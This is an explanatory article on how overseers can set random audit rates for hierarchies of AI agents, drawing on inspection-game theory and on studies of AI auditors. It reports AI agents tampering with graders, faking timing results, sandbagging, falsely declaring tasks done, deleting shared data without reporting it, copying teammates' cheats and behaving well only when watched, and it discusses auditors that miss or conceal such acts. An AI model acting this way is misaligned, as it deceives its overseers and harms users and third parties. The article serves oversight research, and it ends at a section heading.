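# Random Spot Checks in Hierarchies of AI Agents: How Often to Check, Whom, and at Which Level

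## What spot checks are for, and the example used throughout

A spot check is a full examination of one piece of work, picked at random from a pile too large to check completely. Tax authorities audit a small share of returns this way, and factories open a few boxes from each shipment. Work done by AI agents now needs similar checks. These agents are programs built on a language model, and they plan a step, take it, look at the result and repeat. A person can hand a large job to a team of them and get back far more work than anyone can read.

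A taxpayer reacts to the inspection rate, and an AI agent may too, unlike a faulty bolt. The theory of checking someone who can anticipate the check comes partly from arms control in the 1960s, where a treaty might allow only a few inspections a year and the inspected country knew how many, and partly from the economics of crime and taxation. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces its work on language models to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, who modelled an offender as weighing the gain from an offence against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. Economists then applied the same reasoning to tax returns.

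### How a hierarchy of agents divides a job

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, launched a feature called Projects in September 2026. Lindh explains in *Introducing Projects* that the user talks to one coordinating agent, which writes no code itself but directs other agents that do. A large job can last months and involve thousands of these agents. Since November, teams have been able to share a project. In *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer*, Khandelwal describes an engineer, a designer and a product manager who each direct their own coordinator.

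Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the division of labour in more detail, for an earlier research system at the same company. A root planner is responsible for the whole job and splits it up. If a part is still too big, the planner starts a subplanner for only that part, which can start subplanners of its own. Each worker at the bottom takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and has no information about the larger plan. When it finishes, it writes a single report of what it did, with its concerns and any deviations, and the system passes that report to the planner that requested the task. Planners usually run on the most capable models and workers on cheaper ones, according to Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (2026).

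The *overseer* is the person or trusted system at the top of the hierarchy that pays for the checks and sets the rules. A *coordinator* is an agent in the middle that assigns and approves work, and a *worker* is a subagent at the bottom that does the tasks. A *violation* is a forbidden act or shortcut, such as reporting a test as passed without running it.

Much of what the overseer knows about the work comes from reports that the agents wrote, and having a middle level doesn't guarantee that those reports are true. In one version of Cursor's system, a single lead agent had to plan, hand out tasks, review code, merge the results and judge whether the job was done. It began to stop at odd moments, do the workers' tasks itself and declare the job finished when it was not. Lin plausibly attributes this to overload, and nothing in the account suggests intent, but an overseer who relied on the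 agent's declaration would still have been misled.

These hierarchies are common in coding. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) found from talks with companies that deliberate coordination among agents was still rare outside coding in mid-2026.

### Why nobody examines everything

Human attention runs out first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose management had asked them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment, a rough sign that somebody had read the change,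 fell from about 39% to 21%. Reverted changes did not become more common, so the reduced review did no damage that showed up quickly, but that measure misses faults that surface late or never.

Machines can do the reviewing instead. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation says a review by the company's team of agents costs $15 to $25 on average and takes about 20 minutes. By default the agents look for bugs that would break the product and ignore missing tests, so an overseer worried about tests that nobody ran would have to ask for more. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company runs the tool on nearly every pull request of its own. Reviewing everything could be expensive in a large hierarchy. Cursor's research system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved changes) an hour, which would cost $15,000 an hour to review at $15 each, though a commit is usually smaller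 than a pull request and would cost less to review.

Checking also delays work. Lin and colleagues at Cursor once placed a single quality-control agent between the workers and the shared code, but removed it after hundreds of workers queued behind it. They also found that requiring fully correct code before every commit slowed the whole system badly, so they accepted a small, steady error rate, with a clean-up pass before release.

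Blanket machine review also relies on AI agents, so the overseer needs to examine a sample more closely to find out how good the reviews are.

### The example

The numbers below are invented. They stay fixed throughout, so that each later decision about checks can use the same case.

One overseer runs 4 coordinators, each in charge of 25 workers. The 100 workers complete 1,000 tasks a day, ten each.

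| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one check | | $10 |
| Budget | | 100 checks a day ($1,000) |
| Cost to the overseer of an uncaught violation | | $200 |
| Audit rate: probability that a given task gets a check | *p* | 0.1 if the overseer spreads the budget evenly |
| Detection rate: probability that a check finds a violation that is there | *d* | 0.8 |
| False-alarm rate: probability that a check reports a violation in honest work | *f* | 0.02 |
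| Gain: how much better an uncaught violation pays the agent than honest work does | *g* | 1 |
| Penalty: how much worse off the agent is when a check reports a violation than when none is reported | *S* | 10 or 20 |

The unit for *g* and *S* is the reward for one task. A penalty of 10 cancels a worker's reward for one day, and a penalty of 20 cancels its reward for two. The example uses both values because a uniform audit rate of 10% deters violations at a penalty of 20 but not at 10. The $10 check costs somewhat less than Anthropic's real one.

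Checking all 1,000 tasks would cost $10,000 a day. If 1% of tasks contain a violation and catching one in time avoids the whole $200 loss, full checking would catch eight of the ten violations each day and save $1,600. A check on a task with a violation saves $160 on average (0.8 × $200), and every check costs $10, so checks pay for themselves through catches alone only if more than one task in 16 contains a violation.

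At a 1% violation rate, the sample of 100 also costs more than it saves through catches, $1,000 compared with $160. It is worth having only if it deters enough violations, or the overseer learns enough from it, to make up the difference.

### Deterring, catching and estimating

A random check can deter violations, catch them, or help estimate how common they are. One sample can serve all three purposes to some degree, but the best sample for one purpose may be a poor one for another.

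Suppose, for this comparison only, that 20 of the 100 workers handle slow, tedious tests and take a shortcut in 10% of their 200 tasks, while the other 80 do so in 1% of their 800. That makes 28 violations a day, or 2.8% of all tasks. An overseer who only wants to catch as many violations as possible should make all 100 checks on the 20 workers, and will catch about eight a day. The same checks spread evenly over all 1,000 tasks would catch about two.

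The concentrated sample is useless for estimating the overall violation rate. It gives a rate near 10%, more than three times the true figure, and includes none of the other 800 tasks. It is also bad for deterrence, because 80 workers now face no risk of being checked, and if they can find that out, there is no reason to expect their violation rate to stay at 1%. A deterrent sample needs a high enough audit rate wherever a violation would be tempting, including places where nobody has committed one so far. It finds almost no violations when it works, so an overseer who judged it by how many it caught would shut it down.

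The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, runs research audits and "operational" audits for different purposes. Research audits are meant to give a statistically valid picture of how well taxpayers comply, according to *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) by TIGTA, the inspectorate that oversees the IRS. The IRS uses these random samples to estimate part of the gap between taxes owed and taxes paid on time. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) puts the whole gap at $496 billion, or 15% of the total owed, for 2014–2016. Operational audits go to returns that look suspicious. According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Closing the gap* (2007), the main value of the random audits is that they help the IRS learn whom to pick for operational ones.

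A single sample can be used both to catch violations and to estimate how common they are, if every task has some known chance of selection. A violation found among tasks that the overseer checks at a 50% rate then counts as two in the estimate, and one found at a 5% rate counts as twenty. The estimate is noisier where the rate is low. Henderson et al. (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS on a selection algorithm meant to raise revenue and keep the population estimate accurate. The versions that gave the most weight to revenue audited fewer returns that needed no correction. Auditing those returns brings in no revenue, but they are needed to estimate how many people comply.

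### Why the checks are random, and why the overseer announces the rate

With one worker and one task, whatever fixed choices the overseer and the worker make, one of them will want to change. If the overseer is certain to check, the worker does best by working honestly, but then the overseer has spent $10 on a check that finds nothing and would rather have skipped it. If the overseer is certain to skip the check, the worker does best by taking the shortcut, and then the overseer would rather have checked.

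Game theorists call a pair of choices an *equilibrium* when neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Here no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, but there is one in *mixed strategies*, where each side chooses by lottery with fixed odds. The overseer checks with probability *p*, and the worker violates with some probability too. In equilibrium, the overseer checks just often enough that the worker does equally well by taking shortcuts or working honestly, and the worker violates just often enough to make checking worthwhile. Agarwal and colleagues model two AI systems, one that answers questions and one that decides whether to audit the answers, and find that this game also has no equilibrium in definite choices and exactly one in mixed strategies.

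They also warn that gradual adjustment does not in general lead to the equilibrium in this game. This matters for AI because language models change their behaviour gradually during training, so it is safer to treat the equilibrium as a reference point than as a forecast.

In equilibrium, some violations must also remain. If there were none, checks would not be worth making, so the overseer would stop making them and the violations would return. The overseer can avoid this through *commitment*, which means fixing an audit rate slightly above the point where shortcuts stop benefiting the worker, announcing it, and keeping to it even when the checks find nothing. A worker who believes the announcement and responds to it then does best by working honestly every time.

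Keeping to the rate is hard because, in the example, even a day of perfectly honest work costs $1,000 in checks and produces about two reports of violations, both false. The natural reaction is to check less. Users of Cursor's Projects do roughly that during long code migrations. They review every change closely at first and, Lindh writes, review less as the fixes hold up. This is reasonable for catching honest mistakes, since a good record is evidence of skill. It is a weak defence against an agent that can anticipate the pattern, because such an agent need only behave well until reviews become less frequent.

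### Three ways a check can act on an AI agent

So far the worker has been something that weighs its options. Whether an AI agent does so depends on how the check reaches it.

An agent may read about the checks in its instructions, where the overseer states that one task in ten gets a full examination and that a reported violation carries a certain penalty. This changes the agent's behavior only if it believes the statement, connects it with the shortcut it could take, and cares about the penalty. Of the ways described here, only this one needs an agent that can reason about inspection. It is also the quickest to adjust, since a new rate takes effect as soon as the agent reads it.

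Training works without any such reasoning. The developer lets the model attempt many tasks, checks some of them, and lowers the reward whenever a check reports a violation. If violations receive a lower average reward than honest work, each update to the model makes them a little less likely. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentivized" in this sense, meaning that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely whether or not the model thinks about rewards. They trained a small language model to write code and another to check it, and report up to 52% fewer hallucinations (confidently wrong answers) on programming tests. Their method kept changing the rewards during training, so the result is better evidence for training under checks in general than for any fixed audit rate and penalty. The audit rate that matters here is the one used during training. Announcing a rate after deployment has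 no effect on a model that ignores the announcement, and an agent that has learned to recognise when a check is likely may behave well only then.

Removal is the bluntest of the three: the overseer shuts down a worker after a check finds a violation and starts another in its place. The group improves only if the replacement is better. Reid and colleagues doubt that dismissal works for agents as it does for human staff, because agents' identities are short-lived. They also point out that many agents started from one specification can all share the same flaw. In that case, another copy of the same model with the same instructions is no improvement, and the overseer would have to change the model or the instructions for every copy at once.

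Removal is also slow and not very accurate at the example's rates. With the budget spread evenly, each worker gets one check a day on average. A worker that commits a violation in 5% of its tasks lasts about 17 days before its first report, while an honest worker lasts about 50 days before a false alarm gets it reported. A subagent that exists for a single afternoon is unlikely to be caught.

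## Measuring what a check catches and how common violations are

The example treats the detection rate (0.8) and the false-alarm rate (0.02) as known, and has so far mostly assumed that 1% of tasks contain a violation. A real overseer has to estimate these numbers from a pilot sample before setting an audit rate. In the pilot, the checker examines a random sample of ordinary work, mixed with some work the overseer already knows to be honest or faulty. The checker's score on the known work shows how far the overseer can trust its reports on the rest.

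### What a check can consist of

Rerunning the tests is usually the easiest check, since it takes computing time but no judgement. It exposes a worker that reported a test as passed without running it, but only if the test fails. If the test passes, the violation goes unnoticed. A rerun also misses tampering with the tests. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a run in which o3, an OpenAI model, had to build a system for a programming-contest problem. The model noticed that it shared a software library with the grader, and edited the scoring function so that every submission passed. Rerunning that grader would have produced a pass too.

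An auditor can see such an edit by reading the *transcript*, the log of the agent's actions and often its written reasoning. The work this takes depends on the length of the log and how closely the auditor reads it. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) had an AI auditor examine every action in a set of office tasks, which took about 48,000 tokens (word fragments) per run. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the effect of hiding the reasoning from the auditor in *MALT* (2025), its dataset of agent transcripts. Hiding it made little difference to catching *reward hacking*, where an agent uses a trick to pass a task's scoring instead of doing the work, because the trick is usually visible in the code. But it did make *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, harder to catch.

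Redoing a whole task takes about as much work as doing it the first time, and comparing the results is only easy when there is one right answer, since two honest agents can write quite different code. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) describes a check that takes less computation. A language model produces the same text again if the settings, random seed, hardware and software are the same, so a checker can regenerate a short stretch and compare. Regenerating a full 792-token answer took 32 seconds, while regenerating the last 50 tokens took 2.6. By the paper's formula, if an agent tampers with two of an answer's 20 segments, five checkers who each redo two random segments will notice about 66% of the time. But a match only proves that the stated model produced the text from the stated prompt. If the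 model took a shortcut the first time, it will take the same shortcut when the text is regenerated, and the check will not catch it.

Asking an agent whether it cheated takes almost no effort, but *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

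The detection rate therefore depends on both the kind of check and the kind of violation. The example uses a single figure for simplicity, but an overseer who cares about both skipped tests and tampered graders should measure *d* separately for each.

### Seeded faults and the detection rate

To measure *d*, the overseer needs violations it knows exist, and the easiest way to get them is to plant them. In *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, Golle and Mironov (2001) used planted items, which they called *ringers*, to catch cheaters in projects that split a huge computation among many people's computers. The supervisor secretly chooses a few inputs, computes their results, and asks the participant to report any input that gives one of those results. A participant who does the whole share will find every ringer, but if there are ten, one who skips a random half has about a one in a thousand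 chance of finding them all.

The overseer can test the checker in the same way that ringers test the worker, by mixing tasks with known violations, called seeded faults, in with the ordinary ones. If the overseer seeds 50 faults and the checker reports 40, the estimate of *d* is 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.90. At $10 a check, this costs $500, half a day's budget in the example. A fault should count as found only if the report reaches whoever will act on it, because a later filter can discard a correct report.

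The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely planted violations resemble real ones, and realistic violations are hard to make. When METR instructed a model to sandbag, the model's reasoning often mentioned the instruction, which would have revealed the sandbagging to any auditor. A second model edited those mentions out, and METR staff found no wrong edits in the hundred transcripts they read. METR still warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that agents may be capable of subtler sandbagging.

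If the checker finds 95% of planted faults but only 60% of real ones, it will miss 40% of real violations while the overseer will estimate that it misses 5%. A checker that recognises planted work may also examine it more carefully, which also inflates *d*.

Natural violations from past work don't look artificial, but they are a biased sample. METR found its 103 natural examples of reward hacking through odd scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, followed by human review. A cheat that produced an ordinary score and used none of the keywords was less likely to be included, and a checker would probably miss it too. A sensible pilot measures detection rates on both natural and planted faults, and treats the lower rate as more believable.

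Another approach is to plant an opportunity to cheat instead of a finished violation. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into coding tasks so that software can detect whether an agent used one. The rate of cheating can then be measured without a human or AI judge, but only for the shortcuts built into the tasks.

### Known-honest work and the false-alarm rate

Measuring the false-alarm rate requires work known to be honest, which is harder to get than it sounds. METR's dataset contains 1,014 harmless runs that people reviewed and another 8,229 that nobody checked closely, of which METR expects about 6% to be mislabeled. On a set with that error rate, the example's checker would report 2% of the 94% that are honest and 80% of the 6% that are not, so its false-alarm rate would appear to be about 6.7% instead of 2%. METR used only the reviewed runs to measure its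 own auditors.

A small set of honest tasks isn't enough to measure the false alarm rate either. Two false alarms in 100 honest tasks are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%. Narrowing that range to within about one percentage point of 2% takes around 1,000 honest tasks. Checking them would cost $10,000 in the example, or ten days of the budget.

The rate can also change from one batch of work to another. Zhang and colleagues tuned their auditor on one set of runs and tried it on two others. It wrongly reported 24.2% of the 33 safe runs in one and 5.9% of the 68 in the other. Both sets were small, but the difference is large enough that an overseer should measure *f* on their own kind of work rather than take it from a published test.

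### From flags to a violation rate

Call a report of a violation a *flag*, and let *v* be the true share of tasks with a violation. Flags come from violations that the checker catches and from honest work that it wrongly reports:

flagged share = *v* × *d* + (1 − *v*) × *f*

Solving for *v* gives the corrected violation rate:

*v* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests and call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If 100 checks in the example produce 5 flags, the corrected rate is (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.8 − 0.02), or 3.8%. That is about 38 violations a day among the 1,000 tasks, whereas the raw flag rate would give 50.

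The raw share can also be too low. With the example's checker, this happens when more than about 9% of tasks contain a violation, because misses then outnumber false alarms. When violations are rarer, the raw share is too high.

If chance is the only source of error, 5 flags in one day's 100 checks are compatible with a true violation rate anywhere from zero to about 12%. Ten days of the same results, 50 flags in 1,000 checks, would narrow this range to roughly 2% to 6%.

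When violations are rare, errors in *f* distort the estimate more than errors in *d*. If the true detection rate were 0.7, the estimate would rise only from 3.8% to 4.4%. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, all five flags could be false and the estimate would be zero.

Even if all 100 checks in a pilot come back clean, violations could still be common enough to be expensive. Ignoring false alarms, the chance of that result is (1 − 0.8*v*)^100, which falls to 5% when 0.8*v* is about 3/100 (statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three). So *v* could still be as high as 3.75%, and the overseer could be losing up to $7,500 a day to violations. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 375 clean checks, or nearly four days of the budget.

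Ignoring false alarms is reasonable here if a person reviews every flag and dismisses the wrong ones, so that "clean" means no confirmed violation. Somebody should do this anyway, since most flags are wrong when violations are rare. If 1% of tasks contain a violation, 10,000 checks will on average cover 100 violations and flag 80 of them, along with 198 of the 9,900 honest tasks. Only 80 of the 278 flags, or 29%, are true. With the same *d* and *f*, 82% of flags would be true if 10% of tasks contained a violation.

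Checking each flag a second time takes little work in a small sample, since the example's 100 daily checks produce about three flags a day at a 1% violation rate. NIST, the US standards agency, used human review to confirm each successful case of cheating that it reported from old evaluation transcripts. The agency also warned that its AI review tool might have missed other cases, which confirming flags would not find.

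### How accurate AI auditors are

The example's checker raises fewer false alarms than most of the AI auditors that researchers have measured. METR tested its auditors at a threshold where they wrongly flagged 5% of harmless runs, about as many as it thought its staff could review during an evaluation. At that threshold, its best auditors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. The auditors still missed some obvious cases. In one run, an agent that had to make a program faster changed the clock so that time appeared to pass a thousand times more slowly. The auditor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of zero and praised its legitimate optimisations.

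In October 2026, Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests with a similar prompt, two of the original auditors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They also added transcripts of risky actions that agents had taken for real users. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Newer models are apparently not much better at catching sandbagging, and most of the sandbagging examples were artificial.

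Zhang and colleagues tested a cheaper way to audit agents. They replayed 81 harmful and 68 safe runs recorded on a public set of simulated office tasks, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the auditor. In one version, the auditor examined every action. In the other, it examined only actions that simple rules flagged as suspicious, such as a message to an outsider after the agent had read sensitive data. An AI optimiser rewrote the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds. The version with rules caught 37% of harmful runs before this tuning and 73% afterwards.

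The last column of the table applies the calculation above to each result.

| Test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True flags if 1% of runs are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, reward hacking | 87% | 5% | 15% |
| METR, sandbagging | 78% | 5% | 14% |
| Hall and Thompson, reward hacking | nearly all | 5% | at most 17% |
| Hall and Thompson, sandbagging | about 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Zhang and colleagues, every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 7% |
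| Zhang and colleagues, gated | 72.8% | 5.9% | 11% |

These flags would overwhelm a human reviewer in a large hierarchy. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, describing Hall and Thompson's study, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A 5% false-alarm rate would produce that ratio if 3% to 4% of transcripts contained misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet good enough to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. This is consistent with the arithmetic, because the corrected rate can account for the total number of false alarms without anyone knowing which flags are false.

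The gated audit catches a smaller share of the violations in the tasks it checks, but it is probably the better choice for spot checks because it uses fewer tokens. It used about 14,600 tokens per run, compared with 47,800 for the full audit, so the tokens needed for 100 full audits would be enough for about 327 gated ones. If 10 of the example's 1,000 tasks contained violations, the 100 full audits would catch 0.8 of them on average and the 327 gated audits would catch 2.4.

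The gate's weakness is that it follows fixed rules. In five of the ten harmful runs that only the full audit caught, the gate did not forward the action that mattered. In two of those five, the action was a click in a web browser, which the log recorded by number with no description of what the agent had clicked. An overseer who uses a gate should still give some randomly chosen runs a full audit to find out what the rules miss.

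Zhang and colleagues also left out runs where their two sources of labels disagreed and runs where the agent attempted harm without completing it. These runs are probably harder to judge, so both versions may do worse on ordinary work.

Safety filters on the auditing model sometimes rejected a transcript because of its content, and Zhang and colleagues counted each of these refusals as a detection. Fourteen of the gated audit's 59 detections rested only on a refusal, and without them its detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. Counting refusals made sense in that test, where only one safe run triggered one, but it might not in a team that does legitimate security work all day. Hall and Thompson couldn't test Claude Fable 5 or Opus 5 because both models refused to audit the transcripts, though the researchers suspect a different prompt would have worked. A pilot should therefore record refusals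 separately.

A deep investigation costs far more than any of these tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators studied about 1,300 very long transcripts with the help of AI agents, which often directed their own trees of subagents. The investigation used roughly $400,000 of computing credit, or about $300 per transcript, although the money also paid for work on more than 70,000 messages and files the OpenAI agents had exchanged.

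The investigators checked what they could by hand but had to take much of the analysis on trust, and METR gives three reasons to doubt it. The analysis agents made mistakes, some of which took a while to notice, and others probably remain. One agent overlooked a large part of the data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and one described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. Finally, the agents might have lied. The model doing the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models in the incident, so the auditors may share the faults of the agents they audit.

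Seeded faults can measure how often an auditor makes honest mistakes or is too lenient toward the agent under review. They are less useful against a lying auditor, which could report the faults that look planted and leave out the others.

### How far cheating rates differ between models

The violation rate depends heavily on which model does the work. The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, the tracker measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

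InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so models from one company can differ almost as much as models from rival companies.

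The figures are better for comparing models than for predicting a rate, because the 25 scenarios are not a random sample of anyone's work. Still, differences this large would change the whole plan. If the rates carried over to the example, the 100 workers would commit 8 violations a day on GPT-6.2 Astra and 628 on Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the same checker, about 24% of flags would be true for Astra and 99% for Flash. The violations caught would easily justify checks on Flash, while checks on Astra would need some other justification. Changing the model might then reduce violations more than any number of checks. Workers often run on cheaper models than the agents directing them, as Lin describes at Cursor, so the overseer needs a separate violation rate for each level.

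Rates varied much less in AISI's search for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. AISI found these cases with an AI monitor, and estimated how many the monitor missed by testing it on cheating that people had already identified. AISI treats the published rates as lower bounds, which is right if false alarms are rare enough, and it revised the monitor several times to reduce them.

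Real work is the best evidence of how common violations are, when there is enough of it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used AI judges to review 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents. Among other things, the judges looked for agents declaring incomplete tasks done, which is close to the example's violation of reporting a test that nobody ran.

A rate measured on the right model and tasks can still be wrong if the pilot tests workers one at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents heard that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating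 neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The wording of the instructions probably raised all these rates, but it does not easily explain the gap between exposed and unexposed agents. A pilot has to sample the team as it will run, with the same shared records and messages. Violations that spread between neighbours cluster, so the overseer learns less from 100 checks within one group than from 100 checks across the hierarchy. In the example, the overseer should draw 25 tasks at random from each coordinator's group and compare the four results before pooling them.

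## Setting the audit rate for one subagent

Once the overseer has estimated *d* and *f* from a pilot, it can work out how often to check. Game theorists call the simplest case an *inspection game*. One worker has one task, and either does it honestly or commits a violation. The overseer either checks the task or doesn't, and neither side knows the other's choice when making its own.

### The game and the deterrence threshold

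The table gives the payoffs in the running example at a penalty of 20. The worker's payoffs are in units of the task reward, relative to honest work that nobody checks. The overseer's payoffs are average losses in dollars.

| | Overseer checks | Overseer does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Worker violates | worker −15, overseer loses $50 | worker +1, overseer loses $200 |
| Worker is honest | worker −0.4, overseer loses $10 | worker 0, overseer loses $0 |

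A worker that is checked after a violation gains 1 from the violation but has an 80% chance of losing 20. A worker that is checked after honest work loses 0.4 on average, because 2% of such checks raise a false alarm. The $50 is the price of the check plus the expected loss from a 20% chance of missing a $200 violation.

In every cell, one side would do better by switching, so the only equilibrium is the mixed one, where both sides choose by lottery.

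To find the overseer's odds, compare what the worker earns on average from each choice when the audit rate is *p*:

violation: *g* − *p* × *d* × *S*

honest work: −*p* × *f* × *S*

These are equal at the deterrence threshold:

*p\** = *g* / ((*d* − *f*) × *S*)

With the example's numbers, this is 1 / (0.78 × 10), or 12.8%, at a penalty of 10, and 6.4% at a penalty of 20. For 1,000 tasks a day, that means about 128 checks at a penalty of 10 and 64 at a penalty of 20, so the budget of 100 is enough only at the higher penalty.

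The formula includes the false-alarm rate because honest workers also risk the penalty, which makes honesty less attractive. If a check flagged honest work as often as violations, no audit rate would deter violations. Nor would any rate work if (*d* − *f*) × *S* were smaller than *g*, since even a worker certain to be checked would prefer the violation.

In the model, the worker's behavior changes abruptly at the threshold. Suppose the penalty is 10 and the overseer spends the whole budget on a 10% audit rate. A violation then yields 0.2 on average and honest work yields −0.02, so a worker who acts on that small difference violates every time, and the overseer loses about $185 per task. At a penalty of 20, with the same 100 checks, a violation yields −0.6 on average and the worker stays honest.

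It therefore makes sense to leave a margin for error in the pilot. If 50 seeded faults gave an estimate of 0.8 for *d*, the true value could be as low as 0.66, and the threshold at a penalty of 20 would then be 7.8%. Honest mistakes also raise the threshold. Agarwal and colleagues derive the same threshold with an added term for the chance that an honest attempt goes wrong or a shortcut happens to give an acceptable result. If each of these chances is 5%, the gap between *d* and *f* shrinks by a tenth and the threshold rises from 6.4% to 7.1%.

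### What commitment is worth

The overseer's payoffs determine how often the worker commits violations in equilibrium. Counting only the benefit of catching violations, the overseer in the example does equally well by checking or not checking when one task in 16 contains a violation, so the worker's equilibrium violation rate is 6.25%. An overseer free to decide each day would stop checking if violations were rarer than that, and would check as many tasks as it could if they were more common.

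At this violation rate, the overseer loses $12.50 per task on average, whether or not it checks. An unchecked task has a 6.25% chance of costing $200. A check costs $10, plus an average of $2.50 for violations it misses.

An overseer that commits to an audit rate slightly above 6.4% gets honest work and pays only for the checks, about $0.64 per task. For a day's 1,000 tasks, this costs $641 instead of $12,500.

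In the mixed equilibrium, the overseer checks 6.4% of tasks, the rate that leaves the worker indifferent between honesty and violation. Nearly all of the $12,500 is damage from violations that these checks miss. The committed overseer avoids this damage by checking just over 6.4% of tasks, which makes honesty the worker's better option.

*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) analyses an inspector who can announce a mixed strategy in advance. The inspector has the advantage of moving first because the other player has promised to perform a duty and so cannot openly threaten to break that promise. A worker might do well if it could credibly announce that it will take shortcuts in 6% of its tasks whatever the overseer does, but an overseer would replace a worker that said so. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls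 the inspector's position *leadership* and argues that it applies naturally to inspection.

The same thing happens in longer games. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) studies an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to use over many periods. This case needs separate analysis because the other side can count the inspections. The inspector does better by committing to the same random schedule it would have used without commitment, because the other side then acts legally as long as inspections remain.

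Halving the audit rate after a run of clean checks would save $320 a day, but if every worker had the same gain of 1 and noticed the cut, the resulting violations would cost about $195,000 a day. One way to resist the temptation to cut is to have software draw the checks at random and spend a budget approved in advance, so that nobody has to decide every day whether checking still seems worthwhile.

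### Why a larger penalty may not reduce violations

The penalty appears in the formula for the audit rate but not in the one for the violation rate. If the overseer can't commit to an audit rate, doubling the penalty from 10 to 20 halves the equilibrium audit rate from 12.8% to 6.4%, and the worker still violates in 6.25% of tasks. This assumes the overseer could audit 12.8% of tasks. A heavier penalty makes the worker more cautious, so the overseer checks less, until violating is as tempting to the worker as before.

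*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) attributes the argument to George Tsebelis, who applied it to crime and policing in 1989 and 1990. It contradicts Becker's model of the offender, which treats the chance of detection as fixed and so predicts less crime when punishment rises. In Tsebelis's version, the police also respond, so the chance of detection can change.

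Changing the overseer's payoffs does reduce violations in this equilibrium. If a check costs $5 instead of $10, it pays for itself at half the violation rate, so violations fall to about 3.1%. A higher detection rate reduces violations for the same reason.

If the overseer commits to an audit rate, its cost per task is *p\** times the price of a check, so doubling the penalty halves the cost from $1.28 to $0.64. Without commitment, the cost is the price of a check divided by *d*, which is $12.50 at either penalty. An overseer that plans to rely on heavy penalties therefore has more to gain from committing to a rate.

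Even an inspector that commits to an audit rate can cause more violations if its interests differ from those of the people it serves. In *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, Andreozzi (2004) found that when the inspector moves first, giving it stronger incentives to enforce the law leads to more violations. This could happen in the running example if a checking agent earns a large bounty for every violation it finds and sets the audit rate itself. If it announces 6.5%, the workers are honest and it earns nothing. If it announces 6.3%, they violate on every task and 80% of its checks earn a bounty. So an overseer who pays a checker for each violation it finds should not also let it choose the rate.

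### Laboratory tests on people

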